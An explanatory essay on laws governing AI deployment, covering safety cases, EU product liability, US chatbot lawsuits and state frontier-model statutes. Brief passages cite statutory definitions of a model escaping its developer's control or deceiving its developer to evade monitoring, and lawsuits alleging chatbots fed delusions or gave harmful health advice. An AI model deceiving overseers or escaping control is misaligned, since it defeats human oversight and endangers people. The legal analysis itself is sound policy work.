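# Which Laws Govern the Deployment of AI, and Do Any Require Proof of Long-Term Safety?

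## What do authorisation, a safety case and "long-term" mean in law?

Deploying an AI system means releasing it to the public, selling it to customers, or running it inside the company that built it. General commercial and product law applies to AI much as it does to other products. Some legislatures have also passed statutes specifically for AI, the best known of which is the European Union's AI Act. When AI is built into a product that is already closely regulated, such as a car or a medical device, the law for that product applies as well. These laws differ on whether a company needs permission before it deploys, what it must show about safety, and how far into the future that showing must extend.

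No law now in force for general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots, which do many kinds of task) appears to require a long-term safety case. A long-term safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system will stay acceptably safe for a stated period well after release. Some laws for particular products do require safety cases, and require the maker to keep them up to date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a recent set of rules of this kind, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026. The conclusion about general-purpose AI is provisional, because there are many statutes to check and a single one that required a long-term safety case from the maker of a general-purpose model would overturn it.

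### The ladder of legal control

Legal control over a product comes in degrees. At the lowest level, the seller needs to do nothing before sale but answers afterwards, in court or through a recall, if the product hurts someone. Car seat covers sold as accessories are close to this level in the United States. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, told one company that no federal safety standard applied to its seat covers, so it had nothing to certify. The covers still counted as vehicle equipment, though, which makers must keep free of safety-related defects.

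The next level up is self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the legal standards and no outside body approves it before sale. Cars are sold this way in the United States. NHTSA issues no approval stickers or certificates for them. It has run compliance tests since 1968, but carmakers do not wait for the results before selling their cars.

The next level above self-certification is filing, or notification. The company must inform a public body but does not need its approval. Fox Rothschild (2017), a US law firm, gives the example of dietary supplements, which do not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company must notify the agency if a supplement contains a new dietary ingredient.

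The next kind of requirement is assessment by an outside body. In the EU, the maker of a new model of household gas boiler has to submit it to a "notified body", usually a private testing organisation that a national government has designated for the job. The maker cannot lawfully sell the boiler without a certificate from that body.

The strictest requirement is a licence that a public authority can refuse. For example, the FDA generally requires the maker of a mechanical heart valve to apply for approval before marketing it, and to support the application with evidence. "Authorisation" means a decision by a public body, or by a body it has approved, without which nobody may lawfully put the product into use. Filing a document does not count as authorisation, however long it is.

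How much approval a product needs before sale depends on more than its danger. An American manufacturer can certify its own car, but the same car needs type approval in the European Union under Regulation 2018/858, which means an authority must approve the design before anyone sells cars built to it. Lipstick needs no FDA approval, but the colour additives in it do. A pharmacy can compound a drug, mixing it for patients who cannot take the approved version, without any FDA review of that mixture before sale. Legislatures chose these arrangements, like those for AI, often for reasons of history or cost, and could have chosen others.

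### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Unlike other safety paperwork, a safety case has to reach a conclusion about outcomes. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a maker who shows that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests must also explain why those things make the system safe enough. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the maker has to argue otherwise.

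Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. A widely used notation grew out of work at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A claim is something the author says is true. An argument connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the diagram. Context states the conditions under which a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unproved. The diagram cannot contain loops, so no claim can support itself.

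Take an invented robot that drives itself round hospital wards at night and disinfects them with ultraviolet light. The light can injure skin and eyes, so a sensor is meant to switch off the lamp when a person comes in. The maker's safety case might look like this:

| Part | In the robot's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | In any one year, the chance that the lamp shines on a person is below 1 in 100. |
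| Context | Two wards of one hospital, locked from midnight to five; software version 4; about ten accidental entries a year. |
| Argument | The light reaches a person only if someone walks in and the cut-off then fails. Entries are few, and failures are rare. |
| Evidence | The door log for the past year; 3,000 trials in which a tester walked in and the lamp went off every time. |
| Assumption | The light has no other way of reaching a person. |

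Three thousand successes allow the maker to say, with 95% confidence, that the cut-off fails less than about once in 1,000 entries, though not that it never fails. A worse device would probably have failed at least once in so many trials. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.) The argument then combines this rate with the expected ten entries a year to conclude that the chance of a failure in any year is less than about 1 in 100. If the hospital left the wards open and ten people walked in every night, that claim would no longer hold, because the same test results would be compatible with three or four failures a year.

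A reviewer would probably challenge the assumption first. If the ward doors have glass panels that let the light through, anyone in the corridor is at risk and the 3,000 trials are irrelevant. The working group's standard acknowledges that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. The notation makes the steps visible so that other people can challenge them.

People often use "safety case" loosely for other documents, such as a risk assessment, which lists what could go wrong with the robot and estimates how likely and how bad each event would be. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) puts risk assessment at the core of a safety case, but the case also has to argue that the remaining risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP in British practice). This means reducing risk until any further reduction would cost grossly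 more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues warn of the opposite failing, "paper safety", in which a company produces the argument as a bureaucratic exercise without really managing the risk.

A published safety policy sets out a company's plan for all its systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. AI developers call such policies safety frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues point out that complying with one does little by itself to show that a system is safe. Suppose the robot's maker has a policy of never shipping a product that fails more than 1 trial in 500. The safety case would have to show both that the robot meets that threshold and that the threshold is strict enough for a hospital.

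Test reports are only evidence. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which engineers can call safe because of decisions they made throughout the design. Testing an engine against bird strikes is one step among many. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for starting at the end, with tests on a finished system, and inferring safety from a failure to find problems. This criticism seems fair but limited, as Buhl and colleagues note that in some industries developers start the safety case before building anything and revise it throughout the system's life.

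### Three meanings of "long-term"

"Long-term safety" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

*Safety through the operating life.* The hospital's robot gets software version 5, its sensor slowly loses sensitivity, and the hospital refits the wards. Each change can invalidate the safety case made for version 4, even if no one is at fault. The usual remedy is to keep revising the case. The UK Ministry of Defence expects a project to start a safety case at the concept stage, issue reports before user trials, before production and before entry into service, and then add data on how often safety-related events occur in use.

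The new rules for driverless vehicles follow the same approach. UN News lists audited safety management over the driving system's whole life cycle and continuous monitoring after deployment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft also requires manufacturers to submit a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the monitoring scheme in the companion global technical regulation as meant to promote safety over the life of the vehicles.

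The approval regulation is not law yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

Keeping a safety case up to date is a weaker duty than making a long-term one. Under a rolling duty, the robot's maker argues each year that the robot is safe that year, whereas for a long-term case it would have to argue today that the robot will be safe in, say, its fifteenth year, with software nobody has written yet. A safety case can also state when it stops applying. In a sketch of a case for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. If the model exceeds those limits,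 the developer must prepare a new case.

*Harm that appears late* can come from a system that never changes. Suppose a little ultraviolet light leaks under the door each night, too little to burn anyone, and a night porter develops skin cancer twenty years later. A year of flawless monitoring would have missed this, because monitoring detects harm only once it has appeared. Law on hazardous substances has long dealt with such delays. The Ministry of Defence's rules, for example, set record-keeping periods of ten years after an incident for exposure to biological agents, forty years for asbestos and lead, and fifty years for health records on ionising radiation. No statute sets a period for safety cases, but the ministry's legal adviser recommends keeping them for five years after the equipment is disposed of, so the record of an exposure may be kept longer than the safety case.

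*Safety after the operator has lost or given up control.* The hospital might sell the robot to a warehouse that never locks its doors, a thief might take it, or the maker might go bankrupt and stop issuing updates. With software, a developer can give up control suddenly and deliberately. Buhl and colleagues note that a developer may deploy an AI model by letting users reach it through an online interface, or by releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that runs the interface can watch how people use the model, and can patch it or switch it off. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A safety case that relies on monitoring and updates would therefore fail once the weights were released. The developer would need an argument that holds whatever other people do with the model, which is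 much harder to write.

### Four questions for every regime

The same four questions apply to each body of law:

1. Is permission needed before deployment?
2. Who must argue that the system is safe?
3. Who judges the argument, and can they refuse?
4. What period must it cover?

The first question places a regime on the ladder. The second identifies the duty holder, the person or company that the law requires to show and maintain safety. Sometimes there is no duty holder before harm occurs. On the bottom rung, the injured person usually has to argue in court that the product was unsafe, which reverses the presumption behind a safety case.

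A safety case is separate from authorisation. Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. They also describe a much lighter arrangement, in which AI developers would have to submit safety cases to a regulator that had no power to block a release. The safety case could be identical under both arrangements, and a court could also read it afterwards when deciding whether a developer had been negligent. A legislature can also require a licence but ask for test results instead of a safety case.

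For the fourth question, a safety argument counts as long-term only if it is made before release and covers a stated period well beyond it, including the changes that the system and its surroundings will go through in that time. This question is the easiest to answer wrongly, because a statutory duty to monitor a product with no end date can look long-term even though it only commits the company to keep looking.

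## What law applies when an AI system needs no permission?

In most countries, a company can release most software without asking anyone's permission. AI systems may fall under statutes written for AI, such as the EU AI Act and the US state laws on frontier models. Otherwise, general law applies, including contract, consumer protection, data protection, product safety, and tort (the law of compensation for wrongful injury). Most of this general law applies after something has gone wrong, but some parts apply earlier.

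| Body of law | Before anyone is hurt | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A large customer can insist on tests, warranties or a right to audit. | The customer can claim for broken promises, often only up to a cap in the contract. |
| Consumer protection | An authority can act against misleading claims about safety. | Refunds, penalties and court orders. |
| Data protection (EU) | The company must assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. A regulator can order it to stop. | Fines and compensation. |
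| Product safety (EU) | The maker of a consumer product must analyse its risks before sale. | Authorities can order a recall. |
| Tort and product liability | Usually nothing, except that the prospect of paying may make the company careful. | Compensation. |

Data-protection authorities probably have the strongest of these early powers. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. But the order came four months after launch. It dealt with the legal basis for using personal data and the lack of age checks, and did not address whether ChatGPT was safe in other respects.

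The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also begun to regulate the security of digital products, such as routers and cameras. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). From December 2027, they will also have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must generally last at least five years, according to Legal 500's *Product Cybersecurity After The CRA* (2026). They will not have to prove at the time of sale that a product will still be secure in its fifth year.

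### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the final act. Liability is strict, which means an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

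Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so nobody can use the directive to sue over a mistake in an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in the software or just incorrect information. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for any defects the software introduces.

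Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data they do not use for work. Discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not create liability by itself.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it comes with a long list of warnings. A court must consider whether the product can keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It also lists the product's expected lifespan among the things that shape the public's expectations.

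*Updates.* A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. It cannot use that defence if the defect lies in software under its control, or in the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. The manufacturer has control for as long as it is able to supply updates. The directive does not require anyone to issue them, but a company that stops risks liability for the resulting harm. A developer that has released a model's weights could therefore argue that its control over the copies ended on release, and that the defence is available again.

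*Evidence.* Suppose the hospital robot from the earlier example burns a nurse, and she sues its maker. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile. If the maker fails to comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The same presumption applies if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions, and a good safety case would help it do so. The nurse's lawyers would also want to search that safety case for risks the maker knew about and accepted.

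*Unknowable risks.* A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot use this defence just because it failed to look. The wording mentions both the time of sale and the period of the manufacturer's control, so it is unclear which counts. The preamble's main explanation mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a developer still updating its product has to keep up with new research. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product. The defence is important for long-term AI risk because existing tests often cannot detect the failures that worry people most.

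*Time limits.* The injured person has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if a personal injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification, which can include an AI system's continuous learning, starts a new ten-year period, but ordinary updates do not.

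A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many of those are late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as having finished their national laws, with 12 countries under way and 13, including France and Spain, reporting no significant progress. That count seems too low, since at least five of the 27 had finished. Reed Smith, another law firm, had already listed Lithuania as finished in September. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and Latvia's parliament passed its law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Sweden was due to vote in late November on a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's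 *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, but courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions of the directive also differ a little. German courts can order third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which helps claimants, according to Eversheds Sutherland. Britain has not adopted the directive. But in October 2026 its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed bringing software and AI under strict liability. The commission's final report should come in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

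The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American tort law is mostly state law, and an injured person usually makes several kinds of claim at once.

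In negligence, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Following industry custom helps the company's defence, but a court can still find it negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be negligent for ignoring a risk ten years away even if all its competitors ignored it too. The claimant would have to persuade a court that investigating the risk was reasonable at the time. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, can influence what a court considers reasonable.

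A design-defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For a chatbot, that design might stop role-play when a user mentions suicide. California also lets a claimant argue in some cases that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

Failure to warn is a claim that the company did not tell users about a danger. In California, a manufacturer can be strictly liable for this, but only if the risk was known or knowable from the science of the time, so the claim doesn't cover unknowable risks either. It has also been unclear whether software counts as a "product" under American law, and lawsuits against chatbot companies have pushed courts to address the question.

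### Where the chatbot cases stand

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the company's chatbot service, Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including product-liability claims so far as they concerned defects in the app itself. Claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations were weaker. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case, but the judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Garcia, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

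In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims included design defect, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and pointed to misuse of the product. The case seems not to have reached a final judgment or settlement, though California trial-court rulings often go unreported.

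Other cases have produced rulings on procedure. One concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate sued in federal court and his mother's estate in state court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal suit to continue alongside the state one because their allegations differed enough. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The state court has grouped the mother's case with a dozen others against OpenAI.

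The claims are becoming more varied. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits with earlier state claims against Meta in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. All these lawsuits came after the product's release, and the private ones came after someone had allegedly been harmed.

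### Harm twelve years after the sale

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a woodworker an AI program in January 2027 to control the extractor fan in his home workshop. The program learns from use, and over the first few months it learns to run the fan too slowly because that saves electricity. In January 2039, a doctor finds that the woodworker has lung disease from years of breathing fine dust. In the same week, the program switches the fan off while he is varnishing, and the fumes catch fire and burn him.

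Under the EU rules, assuming his country has adopted them, the fire claim is probably too late because the ten-year period ended in January 2037. His lawyer would look for a substantial modification, which would start a new period. If an update in January 2031 had changed the program's purpose in an unforeseen way and made it more dangerous, the new period would run to January 2041 and the claim would be in time. The lawyer might argue that the program's own learning was also a substantial modification, but that learning happened in 2027, so it would not extend the deadline far enough.

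The lung claim has a better chance. If the disease appeared too slowly for him to sue within ten years, the outer limit moves to January 2052. He would still have to sue within three years of learning about the disease, the defect and who was liable. He could ask for the fan's operating records, and might benefit from a presumption if the program proved too complex to explain. The company could not avoid liability by arguing that the program learned the faulty behavior after sale, if the company still controlled the software at the time. It might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but because the danger of wood dust has long been known, it would have to show that nobody could have detected the change in the program.

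In California, both claims could go ahead, because the state has no general cut-off that runs from the date a product was sold. A person has two years to sue for an injury. For a hidden disease, the two years start when the person has reason to suspect that someone's wrongdoing caused it. The deadline to sue over the fire would be January 2041. Other states are stricter. Indiana, for example, generally bars product claims more than ten years after delivery to the first user, which would probably defeat the fire claim.

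Even if he met the deadline, he would still have a lot to prove. The company may have deleted its 2027 test results, and a defence expert would blame twelve years of dust in the motor. If the company has gone bankrupt, the EU directive lets member states pay victims from a compensation scheme but does not require them to have one.

### Could liability make a safety case unnecessary?

Some people argue that a company already has a reason to look for risks if it expects to pay for the harm they cause. It knows its product better than any regulator does, and it can choose the cheapest way to make the product safe. On this view, a compulsory safety case adds paperwork to an analysis that a sensible company would do anyway. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell found that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and poorly when they could not pay for the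 full harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

Long-term AI risk does badly on both of those last points. If a company worth $2 billion has a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million a year. But the company can lose only the $2 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, roughly the most it would spend on prevention if liability were its only motive.

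Delay weakens the incentive further. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $100 million claim due in twelve years costs the company about $32 million in today's money, and the managers who chose to sell the product may have left by then. In the EU, the ten-year limit bars claims for most accidents in year twelve, so a company guided only by liability would have little reason to study its product's second decade, except to look for diseases that develop slowly.

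It can also be hard to prove who caused the harm. Twelve years after a release, several companies' models may have contributed to one accident, and users may have altered some of them. The EU's presumptions make this easier for an individual who can identify the product. They help less if millions of people each suffer a small harm, or if nobody can tell which system was involved.

One answer from defenders of liability is compulsory insurance, which would make more money available and give the insurer a reason to inspect the company. If the $2 billion company had to insure itself for $50 billion, the expected payout would rise to $50 million a year, and the premium should rise with it. An insurer might well demand something like a safety case before offering cover. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear industry research which found that good records of how a company manages risk can lower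 its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence is useful, but nuclear operators also need licences, so it does not show that liability alone would be enough. Insurance also has limits. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do.

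Punitive damages are another answer. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should make the developer pay for the larger risk it took. Developers would then have to pay for risking disasters that nobody could compensate afterwards. But this only works if a small accident happens first and a court can estimate how close the catastrophe was. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For an accident with $1 million in injuries, that usually means less than $10 million, compared with the $500 million of expected damage in the example.

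Weil and others also favour strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Companies would then have more reason to look for risks that a court might not have blamed them for missing. Victims would still have to prove what caused their harm, and a bankrupt company would still be unable to pay them.

Liability therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a safety case where injuries are fairly prompt, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for, but it is a weak one where harm comes late or is very large. Even a company that studied long-term safety because it feared being sued could keep the study private, and outsiders might see it only when a court ordered its disclosure after the harm had occurred.

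## What must a developer do before releasing a frontier model in the United States?

A company releasing a frontier model in the United States generally has to publish documents about it but does not need approval. Three state laws impose these duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress appears not to have passed any law requiring approval of general-purpose models, and the federal government's testing scheme is voluntary. But in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to interrupt access to two models already on the market.

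### Which developers do the state laws cover?

The three laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the laws apply.

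Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would have to publish a basic report at release and disclose serious incidents to the authorities, but it would not need a safety framework. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the start-up would seem to face no fine under these statutes if it published nothing.

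The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
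- escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out most slow harm. If a model's bad medical advice injured one person a week for two years, about 100 people would be hurt, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Bad medical advice is not on the list either.

### Does California require a safety case?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin describes both bills in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 does not require a safety case, though summaries sometimes say it does. The term does not appear in the statute, which AGORA's online collection of AI laws includes as *California SB 53* (2025), and none of the documents the statute requires is equivalent to a safety case.

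The first of these documents is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish and comply with. It must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks it finds, using outside evaluators and protecting the model's weights from theft. One of the ten resembles a safety case, because the company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. But the statute sets no minimum for those safeguards, and it does not require the company to conclude that a particular model is acceptably safe, as a safety case would.

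The second document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish for a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers the contents are basic:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that many companies already publish with a new model.

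The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A company can therefore publish it at the same moment it releases the model, leaving outsiders no time to examine it before release. The developer may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the redactions and gives its reasons where it can.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the published documents some legal weight. It may also encourage companies to claim little, since a company that never predicts how its model will behave in five years cannot be punished for a wrong prediction.

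A developer could promise more in its own framework than SB 53 requires, such as a full safety case before each release. Releasing a model without one would then break the law, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. But the developer could later drop the promise. It would have to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but neither would need a regulator's approval.

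### What must developers report after release?

Developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents". In California they have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
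- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The theft of a model's weights would not meet the first definition if the thieves had not yet used them to hurt anyone, although many people would regard such a theft as one of the worst things that could happen to a developer.

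SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

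SB 53 also protects employees responsible for catastrophic-risk work from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee could in principle alert the state before a release, but the law gives the state no power to delay it.

### Did New York keep its ban on unreasonably risky models?

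The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have barred the largest companies from releasing any model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law removed this ban and a duty to hire an outside auditor every year.

Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature when she signed it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the 2025 article.

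The dropped ban was the closest any of the three states had come to a legal standard for how safe a model must be. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and a court could later have considered whether that risk was reasonable. A safety-case regime would go further by requiring a regulator to approve the developer's reasoning in advance. Under the amended law, the main questions are whether the developer published the required documents, told the truth in them and followed its own framework.

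Hochul's objection has some merit, because "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a technology without settled tests, and a company acting in good faith might not know whether it had met it. But negligence law has always relied on judgements about reasonable care, and courts apply them to new technologies. The legislature could also have tried to define the standard more precisely instead of removing it.

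New York's law is now mostly the same as California's, with a few additions. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine says has broad power to make rules. New York could use that power to make its requirements stricter over time.

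New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, but not to obtain authorisation. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The codified version, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), has the same wording. A developer must give its names and addresses, its principal owners and three people the state can contact, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The office can demand other information, but the statute sets no safety test that a developer has to pass before filing.

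### What does Illinois add?

Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

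Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, as in New York, and to have a framework from 1 January 2028. The act sets no delayed start date for the duty to publish a transparency report, so that duty seems to apply from 2027.

Audits also begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the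 redacted copy to the state.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements, and how good its internal controls are. This is narrower than a review of a safety case, because the auditor does not have to decide whether any model is safe. A company that faithfully follows a framework allowing a high level of risk can still receive a favourable audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit as one of the features that set Illinois apart from the other two states. The audit is probably the most useful of these features, because outsiders at present mostly have to trust a developer's account of its own compliance.

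| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
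| Filing needed before deployment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator's power to refuse a release as unsafe | None | None | None |

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with AI certification and auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and neither, in the form described here, would have required certification before release.

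### Could a state stop a dangerous release?

A hypothetical company with $800 million in revenue plans to release a model in March 2028. Under its published framework, the company will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons unless the model has strong safeguards. Its tests show that the new model can give such help and that users can easily bypass the safeguards. The company releases it anyway and describes the test results accurately in its transparency report.

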